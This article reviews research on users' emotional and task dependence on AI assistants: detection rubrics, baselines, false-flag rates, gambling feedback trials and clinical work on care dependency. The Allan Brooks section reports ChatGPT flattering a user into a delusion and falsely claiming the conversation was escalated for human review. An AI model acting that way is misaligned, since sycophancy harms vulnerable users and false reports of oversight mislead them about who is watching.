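The rubric also lists what does not count as evidence. Long conversations, repeated sessions, intimate disclosures, and questions about many parts of life may reflect only heavy use. Expressing gratitude or calling the assistant a friend doesn't count either. Requests for reassurance or permission belong on other scales. Several of the 14 companion-app behaviours would therefore not raise a user's rating above "none".

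These exclusions bring the rubric close to the impairment test. They also make it miss people who don't know they are dependent. Someone who has never had to go a day without the assistant, or who has but didn't mention it, will probably be rated "none". Some of the rubric's examples describe months of use, including one with 15 to 20 conversations about the same relationship. The classifier processed each conversation separately, so it could detect such a history only if the user described it.

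Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales. Its ratings matched the human ones exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Reliance was among the scales with the most exact matches. An error of one level is still serious for this purpose, because it can label a student who feels odd studying alone as someone who can't cope.

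The team then examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Many users consulted Claude compulsively, some asking whether to shower or eat first. Others dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, said that only Claude understood them, or worried about message limits and losing a conversation. Most had some human support, but it had gaps. In about a quarter of cases, the user had no human support, was estranged from it or rejected it.

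A classifier that reads a whole conversation can find signs of compulsion in the text. But these findings come from model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, which the team found were not always faithful to the originals. The findings are more useful for learning what the signs look like than for counting them.

### How common are the signs?

In Anthropic's summary of the study, mild reliance appears in about 1 in 150 conversations, moderate in 1 in 450 to 500, and severe in 1 in 2,500, or slightly less than 1% in total. This is far below the 63.2% on companion apps, for at least two reasons: people use Claude largely for work and study, and the rubric excludes much of what the companion-app coders labelled.

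OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an "emotional reliance taxonomy" that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would have been roughly 1.2 million people.

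The two percentages together suggest that most of what a very attached person types probably looks ordinary. If the people OpenAI flagged sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages showed such attachment. If they sent more, the share was smaller. The pattern was similar on the companion apps, where 13.6% of users' messages were labeled in transcripts that had at least one label.

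OpenAI's estimate is less certain than its decimal places make it look. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, that detecting them means accepting some false positives, and that its figures may change as its methods improve. It reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, but they might agree more or less often about which users were too attached. The estimate also covers only emotional attachment, so it leaves out people who can no longer write or make decisions without help.

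None of these numbers gives the share of users who are dependent. Anthropic counted conversations, and one severely dependent person could have dozens in a week. OpenAI counted people, but only those whose messages showed signs of dependence that week.

It is also unclear whether dependence is becoming more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and November 2025. Moderate and severe signs of weakened judgement became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Reliance also rose, but less than signs of user distress or crisis.

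People who press a feedback button are not typical users, and their reasons for pressing it may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer people complain, and personal conversations become a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide. Anthropic can't separate these explanations, so the trend is a good reason to keep measuring but weak evidence that more people are becoming dependent.

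In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of weakened judgement. Providers therefore can't take a user's satisfaction as evidence that a conversation was free of this risk.

### Signs of task dependence

The clearest sign of task dependence in a conversation is repeated requests for finished scripts. Sharma and colleagues rated this on a separate scale, for handing over decisions and actions that involve the user's own values. In one group of conversations, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them messages with emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. They accepted the answers with few or no changes and came straight back for the next line, for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

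Complete scripting was the most common pattern among the 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe on that scale. Some users said they couldn't think for themselves. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is better evidence of harm than the request for a script, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

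A single request for a complete text is little evidence of growing reliance. The user may want a finished invitation because she is busy, or a finished complaint because she is writing in a second language. Stronger evidence is when she asks for text that is supposed to express her own feelings, or comes back for instructions at every step.

Another sign is that a person stops attempting a first draft. The rubric's mild level includes turning to the AI before trying alone, and discomfort with tasks the person used to manage. For example, a student who used to paste in her own paragraph and ask for comments might now paste in only the assignment. Detecting this change would require a record of her earlier requests, and neither research team tested a detector for it. She may also have reasonably decided that this kind of essay isn't worth her time.

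People may also stop checking the assistant's answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in research on AI-assisted decisions, reliance becomes overreliance when a person accepts wrong or harmful output. Task dependence therefore has a clearer test than emotional dependence. If the assistant makes an error and the user builds on it for the next ten messages, she probably hasn't checked it. Careful people miss errors too, so one missed error is weak evidence of dependence, but a series of them is stronger evidence.

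A user's failure to object is much weaker evidence of reliance, because most people don't argue with an assistant anyway. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% across other subjects. A user who never objects may also be checking the assistant's answers where it can't see, by testing the code or asking a colleague.

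The same caution applies when a user mentions no other source of help. In the guidance study, only 22% of people mentioned another source, whether friends, family, professionals or digital sources. Some said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Their heavy use may reflect a shortage of other help that predates the assistant.

Published figures probably miss a lot of task dependence. Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical conversations, and their rubric does not count extensive use for coding, research or learning as dependence without emotional dependence. A programmer who can no longer write a function unaided would be counted only if he said so in a conversation that passed the screen. Yet the young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly described this kind of difficulty.

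### Reading the signs

Any of these signs can have a harmless cause. They deserve more attention when they recur or when several appear together, as with the woman who both felt she had no one else and let a chatbot guide her relationship.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often shares private troubles | The assistant is becoming a main source of comfort | Typing helps the person think |
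| Treats the assistant as a friend or partner | An emotional bond is growing | Playfulness or good manners |
| Says that only the assistant understands | Other relationships are losing ground | Gratitude in the moment, or a subject that is unsafe to raise at home |
| Feels no need to talk to others | The assistant is crowding people out | The person likes solitude and is content |
| Tries to cut down but keeps returning | Lost control | A job or course requires the assistant |
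| Is distressed by outages, message limits or lost conversations | Difficulty coping without it | A deadline, or the loss of useful work |
| Returns several times a day with the same worry | Reassurance-seeking has become compulsive | The situation is still changing |
| Asks it to settle small everyday choices | Lost confidence in their own judgement | Illness or exhaustion makes choosing hard |
| Asks for finished scripts at every step | The person has handed over decisions as well as wording | Lack of time, or writing in a second language |
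| No longer attempts a first draft | Fading skill or confidence | The task isn't worth learning |
| Builds on the assistant's errors | The person has stopped checking | The error was hard to spot |
| Mentions no other source of help | Support has narrowed to the assistant | The subject never came up, or other help costs too much |

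## How could an assistant tell that reliance is growing from one session to the next?

To tell whether a user's reliance is growing, an assistant has to compare two periods of that person's use, so it needs a record of the earlier one. A single sign of reliance isn't enough, because a user who tells the assistant that nobody else understands her may have been saying so for a year or may have started last week.

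### Comparing people with their own past

Take two invented users. A programmer opens the assistant about 30 times a week, give or take 6, and a retired man opens it about 4 times, give or take 1.5. Last week she opened it 32 times and he opened it 9 times. A limit of 20 sessions a week for everybody would flag her and miss him. A within-person test measures how unusual the week was for that person:

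z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the week's count, m is the person's usual count, and s is the usual variation from week to week (the standard deviation). Her z is 0.3 and his is 3.3, so only his use has clearly changed. He may only be planning a holiday, but the shared limit would not have flagged the change.

Some gambling companies already compare a customer's behavior with that customer's own past. Playscan, a tracking tool of the Swedish state-owned operator Svenska Spel, defines risky play as an escalation of time or money spent, according to *A Normative Feedback Intervention on Gambling Behavior* (Berge, Abrahamsson and colleagues, 2022). *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about software that offers help to people who are struggling with survey questions. The software adjusts its threshold to each person's skin conductance and mouse movements,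 because what signals struggle in one person may be normal in another. In an experiment with 32 people, this cut the share of missed moments of struggle from 50.9% to 22.9%. However, the comparison versions offered help at random or adjusted in the wrong direction, so the experiment doesn't show that a personal threshold works better than a common one.

A system can also miss steady growth if it compares each month only with the one before. If someone starts at 4 sessions a week and their use grows by 5% every week, each month is only about 22% above the last. An alarm set at 50% would never go off, even though the person would be having about 14 sessions a week after half a year. An early baseline would catch this, but people's first weeks with a new product are often unusual, so a system probably needs both an early baseline and a recent one.

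Users often can't tell an assistant how their use has changed. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the US who used general assistants for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had drifted from work, study or planning into personal matters without noticing. One person noticed only when a conversation left them surprisingly upset, and said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

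### What the record has to contain

Five kinds of information would cover most of the changes that matter.

| What to store | Change it could reveal | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | Use is rising for this person | Usage logs |
| Dates and times | Gaps between sessions are shrinking, or use is moving into the night | Usage logs |
| Topic of each session | Tasks are giving way to personal troubles, or one worry keeps returning | A model labels each session |
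| Other people the user turns to | Friends, relatives or a therapist are dropping out of the user's accounts | A model labels each session |
| Whether the user tried first | Drafts and attempts are giving way to bare requests | A model compares similar tasks |

Counts and dates are easy to collect and don't require anyone to read a conversation, but by themselves they only measure heavy use. The other three are more closely tied to dependence but easier to get wrong. For example, a woman mentions asking her sister for advice in 3 of 6 personal conversations one month and in 3 of 20 a few months later. The drop from 50% to 15% could mean the assistant is replacing her sister, but she may be talking to her sister as often as before. A system would need to track both the number and the share, and it would still have to ask her whether she and her sister talk less.

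OpenAI already carries some safety information from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them.

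This shows that cross-session notes can work for acute danger. OpenAI does not use them for dependence, which would be harder. A threat can be flagged and recorded as soon as the user types it, but a passing mention of a sister only becomes significant if the user later stops mentioning her. A system would therefore have to record ordinary facts about every user and keep them for months. Errors would also accumulate, because a wrong note from March would become part of the baseline for June.

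### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider screens 100,000 users, of whom 150 are dependent. That rate, 0.15%, is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show heightened attachment, and it is used here only as a plausible order of magnitude. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 90% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These assumptions are generous, since researchers don't yet agree on how to measure dependence.

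The test flags 90% of the 150 dependent users, or 135 people. It also flags 1% of the 99,850 users who aren't dependent, or about 999 people. Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, about 12%, are correct. The test is accurate, but there are so many more users without the problem that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

One remedy is to wait for a second flag. If the two flags were independent, the test would catch 0.90² × 150, or about 122 dependent users, and wrongly flag only 0.01² × 99,850, or about 10 others. About 92% of the flags would be right, but the test would miss about 28 dependent users instead of 15.

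But errors about one person tend to repeat. A novelist who drafts love letters in a lonely character's voice will set off the detector every week, and so will a night nurse who chats at four in the morning. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks if some of the 999 false alarms recur.

| Rule | Dependent users flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 135 | 999 | 12% |
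| Two flags, errors independent | 122 | 10 | 92% |
| Two flags, 10% of false alarms repeat | 122 | 100 | 55% |
| Two flags, 30% of false alarms repeat | 122 | 300 | 29% |

The second flag should therefore come from a different kind of evidence. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a model that evaluated each of 30 synthetic dialogues five times, and combined the results under rules that ranged from tolerant to unanimous. Repeating the evaluation can cancel out random errors, but the same model reading the same text will probably repeat a systematic one. The model also sometimes flagged a dialogue at the user's first prompt, which can't be evidence of change. A rise in night-time sessions together with fewer mentions of friends would be more convincing, because writing love letters for a novel wouldn't explain either change. Nguyen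 and colleagues similarly want any intervention to be triggered by recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated signals.

Repeated screening adds more false flags. If the test ran every week and its errors were independent, about 41% of users without a problem (1 − 0.99⁵²) would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. Because errors tend to recur for the same users, fewer people would be affected, but the novelist would be flagged all year. How sure the assistant should be before it raises the subject depends on how much a wrong guess would harm the user.

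### What gambling companies learned from play records

Online gambling companies have worked on this for longer and have cleaner data, because every bet leaves a record of time and money. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviews 56 articles and two reports from 15 years of research on such data. The intensity, frequency and variability of gamblers' play, and how often they deposit money, can reliably separate them into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Play records can also help predict who will close an account or ask the company to bar them from playing.

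However, few studies checked the risk groups against what gamblers reported about themselves. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a later review, likewise found that harm detectors rely on proxies instead of clinical diagnoses. A model that predicts who will ask for a ban may miss people who are in as much trouble but never ask.

*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* compared players' answers to a nine-question screening test with their previous 30 days of records. To capture chasing losses, it measured how often a player ended a session with an almost empty account and how often they deposited again during play. These measures come close to recording lost control directly. Assistants have no measure as clear, though how often a user removes a daily limit they set themselves might come close.

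The best evidence on feedback comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with customers whose losses over the previous year were in the top 0.5%. The researchers grouped customers of the same sex and similar age and losses into 1,003 trios, then randomly assigned one member of each trio to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. Callers asked customers to estimate their losses for the year, offered to tell them the real figure, and encouraged them to reflect on it. The average call took six minutes.

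*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* measured theoretical loss, which is the amount wagered multiplied by the share the company expects to keep. This measure removes the effect of luck. Over 12 weeks, theoretical loss fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact. Over 12 months, it fell by 30%, 13% and 7%, respectively.

A lasting gap of 23 points is a large effect for a six-minute call. It probably overstates what a company would achieve across all its heavy customers, because the published 12-month curves cover only the 596 trios in which both the call and the letter got through. People who pick up the phone may be easier to persuade. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* also says the result needs replication elsewhere.

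Norsk Tipping chose these customers because they had lost a lot, whether or not their losses were rising. The trial supports telling heavy users about their use, but doesn't show whether spotting an increase early prevents harm. At the end of the call, staff also judged 58% of the heavy casino players ready to change, but only 26% of the heavy lottery players, so heavy losses didn't mean the same thing for everyone.

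Automatic messages have had smaller effects. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) showed some Norsk Tipping players their losses for the past month and a six-month chart. Others got general advice, a comparison with the average player or some combination. The median player's theoretical loss fell by 42% in the week after reading a message, compared with 36% in the control group.

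So most of the drop would probably have happened anyway, and without a control group the researchers could easily have credited all of it to the messages. The Swedish study by Berge and colleagues had no control group, which is a reason for caution about its results. Wagering in that study fell in the four weeks after players entered an online test that offered feedback on their gambling, and it was still somewhat lower at 12 weeks. Even the six-point gap in Norway is uncertain, because only 5,528 of the 17,452 selected players took part and the researchers had to calculate the change differently for the control group, who had no message to read.

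One finding relevant to the choice of baseline is that telling players how they compared with the average player added no significant benefit to showing them their own figures. General advice produced the smallest change of any message, though again the difference was not significant. In a separate study, *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, general videos and quizzes made no difference to gambling compared with a control group. By contrast, the Gambling Policy and Research Unit (2026) reports that activity statements reduced simulated gambling in a trial with more than 5,000 people. Together these results mildly favour showing people their own history over teaching them about the risk in general.

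An assistant's provider should expect less from showing users a chart of their sessions than a gambling company can expect from showing gamblers their losses. Losing money is itself a harm, and most gamblers would rather lose less. A user who sees that her sessions are rising may only conclude that she has found a product she likes.

### Three weeks of signals in the Allan Brooks case

Detecting growing reliance also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he believed this for around three weeks and spent 300 hours on it, which would be about 14 hours a day. The harm was delusion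 more than dependence, but the case left an unusually complete record of signals building up.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

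These classifiers measured the assistant's behaviour, which a provider can check without judging the user's state of mind. But nobody has published the same figures for people who came to no harm. ChatGPT was flattering many users that spring, so a rate of 85% might have been unusual to Brooks or common across much of the user base. The hours he spent and his repeated questions would have been more distinctive signals. Toronto Life reports that he asked ChatGPT the same question over and over during the three weeks.

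Brooks finally reported the problem himself, and a person's own account is better evidence than any classifier score. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation and later told Brooks that it was "marked for human review". ChatGPT can do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. When Brooks wrote to the support team about severe psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He sent two more detailed messages and got no sign that anyone had understood. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its responses to distress and added encouragement to take breaks.

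Brooks broke free of his delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to an extract from the New York Times report on Longreads, Gemini could recognise the delusion because it got the whole story in one message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. Growing reliance may be just as hard for an assistant to recognise during the conversation, because each request differs only slightly from the last. This is a reason to give a dated summary to a separate model that took no part in the conversation, much as OpenAI uses a separate model to write its safety summaries.

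Ordinary memory does not by itself detect growing reliance. A month before the Brooks episode, OpenAI had given ChatGPT access to details from users' earlier chats, and Toronto Life argues that this helped it tailor its answers to what Brooks wanted to hear. The same history could help a model notice a change in reliance or reinforce it, depending on how the provider trains the model to use the information.

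### What the record leaves out

Even a perfect record would cover only one account with one provider. Most of the gambling studies that Delfabbro and colleagues reviewed had data from a single company, so researchers could not follow a customer to a competitor. Someone who uses one assistant for work and a companion app at night would look like a moderate user to both providers. If she then moved her night-time conversations to the assistant, its records would show a steep rise even though her total use hadn't changed.

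A shared account can make reliance seem to grow when no individual's has. Suppose a father uses an account for recipes, and then his daughter starts using it for chemistry homework and her quarrels with friends. The record now looks like that of one person whose use has doubled and turned emotional. Deleting memory hides real growth, because the assistant then treats someone who has used it for two years as a new user and takes her current, higher level of use as the baseline.

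The biggest thing missing from session records is the person's life offline. Use may rise because of an exam, a new baby or a death. Many people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had lost therapy or never been able to afford it, and for most of them the chatbot provided help they lacked rather than replacing a person. Their records might look the same as those of someone who had stopped calling her friends. A system could notice that a user no longer mentions her therapist, but not whether she quit or her insurance ran out.

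### Is this surveillance?

A system that records when people are lonely, whom they confide in and whether they can still write their own emails is monitoring them closely, whatever its purpose. Providers already store much of this information. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026) quotes the study's findings that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked, 52% contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it.

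A dependence monitor would need more information than the provider already has, including facts about users' sisters and therapists who never agreed to appear in it. This weakens the argument that a provider with so much information should at least use some of it for the user's benefit. The monitor would also give a company that profits from use a list of the customers least able to leave, and it might drive away people it is meant to protect. Participants told Vecchione and colleagues that they confided in a chatbot because they felt no judgement there, and some expected privacy that the law does not give them.

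Several safeguards would reduce these risks. OpenAI's summaries have a narrow purpose, expire, and are not used for general personalisation. A provider could also run its detectors on its own machines, as Nguyen and colleagues did, keep only weekly counts and topic labels, delete the text they came from, and bar its marketing and product teams from using the record. Storing less makes detection worse, because nobody can check the conversation to see whether the love letters were fiction.

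The gambling trials suggest a less intrusive design, in which the company gives the record to the person it describes. Norsk Tipping's callers asked customers whether they wanted to hear their losses before reading them out. An assistant's provider could offer every user a private chart of their own sessions and topics, which would avoid singling anyone out because of a flag that is probably wrong. The user can also explain most of what the record misses, since she knows about the other app, the exam and the daughter who borrows the account. If she turns memory off or deletes the chart, the provider should not rebuild the comparison from its logs.

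## What do clinicians do when a client comes to lean on them too much?

Psychotherapists want patients to lean on them a little, because people rarely open up to someone they don't trust. But some patients come to feel they can't manage without the therapist. Clinical research suggests that wanting contact with a helper is less worrying than believing nobody else can help, and that helpers should change how they help rather than simply refuse.

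### Measuring dependence on a therapist

Researchers call a patient's dependence on a therapist or treatment "care dependency". In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire to measure care dependency and tried it on 742 Dutch outpatients. The final version has 18 statements in three groups. Submissive dependency means leaving decisions to the therapist ("I present all my decisions to my therapist"). Need for contact includes missing the therapist and dreading the end of treatment. Lack of perceived alternatives is the belief that nothing else would work ("Only my therapist can help me with my problems").

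One group of statements they dropped, which included "My therapist really understands me", turned out to describe an ordinary good relationship. Agreement with these statements correlated only 0.24 with patients' own view of whether they were dependent on treatment, compared with 0.60 for statements about a lack of alternatives. If the same is true of assistants, a provider that counts affectionate messages is mostly measuring how well people get on with its product.

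Patients with higher scores on the questionnaire had somewhat worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.21), but also a better working relationship with their therapist (about 0.3). *Psychometrische Validierung der deutschen Version des Care Dependency Questionnaire* (2025) found the same pattern among 376 German patients with a shorter version of the questionnaire. But the German scores correlated only 0.24 with patients' own ratings of their dependence, compared with 0.58 in the Dutch study. Patients and researchers may mean different things by "dependence", just as many young adults who called themselves dependent on chatbots disagreed with the items on existing scales.

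Estimates of how common the problem is also vary widely. *"I Need You!" Patients' Care Dependency Patterns During Psychotherapy for Personality Disorders* (Geurtzen, Karremans and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which 5% to 18% of current or former patients felt highly dependent on treatment or even "addicted" to their therapist. In *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, 45.2% of inpatients with chronic or treatment-resistant depression reported some dependence on their therapist. The higher figure may reflect more serious illness, a broader question or both.

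### When dependence helps and when it hinders

The 2023 study followed 113 people with personality disorders through nine months of group therapy, which most attended four or five days a week. The table shows their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What patients felt | Start of treatment | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves decisions to the therapist | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| Needs contact with the therapist | 3.49 | 4.33 |
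| Sees no alternative to the treatment | 4.56 | 3.62 |
| "I am dependent on my treatment" | 4.92 | 3.83 |

Patients wanted more contact with their therapists over time, yet they saw more alternatives and felt less dependent. The symptoms of those who came to see more alternatives also tended to fall more. A growing need for contact had no measurable link to recovery, so a therapist who tried to stop patients becoming attached would probably have been working on the wrong problem.

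But recovery may have come first, because people who feel better can see more options. Many questionnaires were also missing, so the main analysis of change over time could use only 35 patients.

Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, measured dependence every two weeks in 100 patients at a German day clinic for depression. All three parts of dependence, including the need for contact, fell during the eight-week programme. Patients who saw fewer alternatives had slightly worse depression. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with 0.44 more points on a depression scale that runs to 27. The other two parts had no significant link with depression in the main analysis, but the links became significant when the researchers added 75 earlier patients.

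*Care dependency may help and hurt psychological treatment* (2019) found a similar split among 136 psychotherapy students treated by fellow students. Those with a greater need for contact had a better relationship with their therapist, while those who saw fewer alternatives wanted more strongly to continue treatment. Across these studies, the most consistent warning sign is a client's belief that no other help is available.

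The German clinic's results are also relevant to relationship-seeking. Some of its patients had a therapy called CBASP, in which therapists regularly tell patients how the patients' behaviour makes the therapists feel. Others had metacognitive therapy, in which the therapist keeps more distance and concentrates on worry and rumination. Glanert and colleagues found no significant difference in dependence between the two groups.

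This seems to conflict with the month-long trial in which a warm AI made people more attached than a cold one. But the groups in the therapy study were small (41 and 55 patients), and clinicians chose the therapy with each patient instead of assigning it at random. CBASP therapists also reveal both negative and positive reactions so that patients can learn how they affect other people. A chatbot that claims to have missed a user doesn't teach her this.

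### How reassurance keeps anxiety going

Reassurance can make a client's problem worse. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts, such as checking or washing. For example, a man with OCD might be unable to stop thinking that he has left the gas on.

1. The thought makes him anxious, so he asks his wife whether the stove is off.
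2. She tells him it is, and he feels relieved.
3. The relief rewards him for asking, so his urge to ask is stronger the next time.
4. He never finds out that the anxiety would have faded without an answer.
5. The doubt comes back, because no answer can make him completely certain. She might not have looked properly.
6. He asks again, and she answers because refusing would upset him.

Clinicians call the wife's behaviour "accommodation", which means changing what one does to spare an anxious person distress. ABCT, a professional association for cognitive behavioural therapy, explains that answering such questions makes the person feel better in the short term but worsens the symptoms in the long term.

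Some people who keep asking want certainty, and others want comfort. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed patients about reassurance and support. Those with health anxiety did not report seeking support. This is no more than a hint, since there were only 20 interviews, but sympathy may do little for someone who wants to know whether a mole is cancer.

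Neal and Radomsky (2019) point out in *How Do I Say This?* that if relatives stop answering, the anxious person may ask fewer questions but become more distressed, and may find the refusal unhelpful. They propose that partners offer support for coping instead. The wife could tell her husband, without discussing the stove, that she can see he is frightened and that she thinks he can get through the next ten minutes.

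### Reducing accommodation with SPACE

Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) applies this idea to anxious children. The therapist meets only the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a version with 12 weekly one-hour sessions. Parents learn to acknowledge the child's fear while expressing confidence that the child can cope with it. They then look for all the ways they accommodate the anxiety and choose one to change.

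Parents reduce one accommodation at a time. For example, a mother who lies beside her daughter until she falls asleep might plan to leave after ten minutes. The parents tell the child the plan in a letter before they start. The change can be hard on everyone. *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)* lists extra modules for parents whose child becomes disruptive or threatens self-harm.

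Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 to SPACE or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with no treatment for the parents. The trial found that SPACE was not worse than CBT by more than a set margin. According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, 87.5% of children improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5% with CBT.

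Changing the helper's behaviour can work about as well as treating the anxious person directly, though it is less clear that reduced accommodation was the reason. Parents reduced accommodation more in SPACE than in CBT, yet the children's scores on anxiety questionnaires improved about equally. Accommodation also fell in the CBT group, where nobody coached the parents, perhaps because calmer children demand less of it.

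The trial had no untreated group either, so we can't tell how many children would have improved anyway. In *Tele-SPACE*, 50 mothers took the programme in groups by video. They reported that their children were less anxious and that they themselves accommodated the anxiety less, but this study had no comparison group at all, so it has the same problem.

### Raising a habit without confrontation

Unlike parents who enter SPACE, many people with a troublesome habit have not yet decided that something should change, and telling them that they have a problem often starts an argument. Motivational interviewing, which therapists first used for alcohol misuse, is meant to avoid this. *Digital Interventions to Enhance Readiness for Psychological Therapy* describes the therapist as guiding rather than directing. She asks open questions, explores the pros and cons of changing, and draws out any gap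 between the person's present life and the one they want.

*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes the theory that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say. Researchers therefore count "change talk", meaning a client's statements in favour of change, and "sustain talk", statements against it.

The evidence only partly supports the theory. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis of studies on drinking, drug use, gambling and other behaviour. When therapists advised, confronted or directed clients, the clients argued more against change. But the recommended methods were associated with more talk both for and against change. The amount of talk for change did not predict later behaviour, although its share of all talk for and against change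 did. More talk against change was associated with slightly worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials for depression*, which also covers harmful drinking, similarly concludes that reducing clients' arguments against change matters more than encouraging arguments for it.

The choice of question therefore seems important. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of the replies favoured staying the same (sustain talk) and 8% favoured change (change talk). When a question covered both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. By analogy, asking a user why she relies on an assistant so much might only prompt her to defend her reliance.

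These studies of talk can't show that the words themselves change behaviour, because people who argue against change may have been less willing to change from the start. The randomised phone calls to Norway's heaviest gamblers are stronger evidence that a respectful conversation helps, although hearing their true losses may explain part of the effect.

### Spacing out and ending treatment

Therapists can also reduce dependence by gradually seeing a patient less often. *Schema therapy for borderline personality disorder* describes a programme whose sessions went from weekly to fortnightly, then monthly. At each reduction, the groups talked about what they had achieved, but some patients still found every step disruptive. Recommendations for such patients include negotiating an end date, discussing worries about it well in advance, building up the patient's other resources and keeping the therapist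 available in a crisis.

In their 2023 study, Geurtzen and colleagues similarly advise therapists to remind patients that treatment will end, help them find other support and encourage them to act on their own. They also cite a survey of 134 people who had received therapy for depression, about 29% of whom felt worse after therapy ended because they missed the conversations.

Little research shows which way of ending therapy works best. *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review, notes that writers on the subject repeatedly express surprise at how little research there is. It raises basic questions, such as who should initiate the ending and how far ahead the therapist and client should discuss it.

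Therapists can find it hard to end treatment too. In the interviews for *Mentalizing the therapist*, one therapist thought that only about one in five decisions to prolong treatment had been good, and that the rest had mostly spared both patient and therapist the pain of ending. Another said that an extra period of therapy let the therapist finish feeling calmer, even if the patient had made no more progress.

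### The dependency paradox

Research on couples gives helpers a reason not to encourage independence from the start, even if too much help can make people dependent. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney tested whether people function more independently when their partner accepts their dependence at times of need.

Her two studies used couples' own reports and laboratory observations of how they behaved together. She also experimentally varied the help that people received from a partner during a task, and followed couples for six months to see how independently they pursued their goals. The results from all of these methods supported the hypothesis. A likely explanation is that people attempt more on their own when they are confident of getting help if things go wrong.

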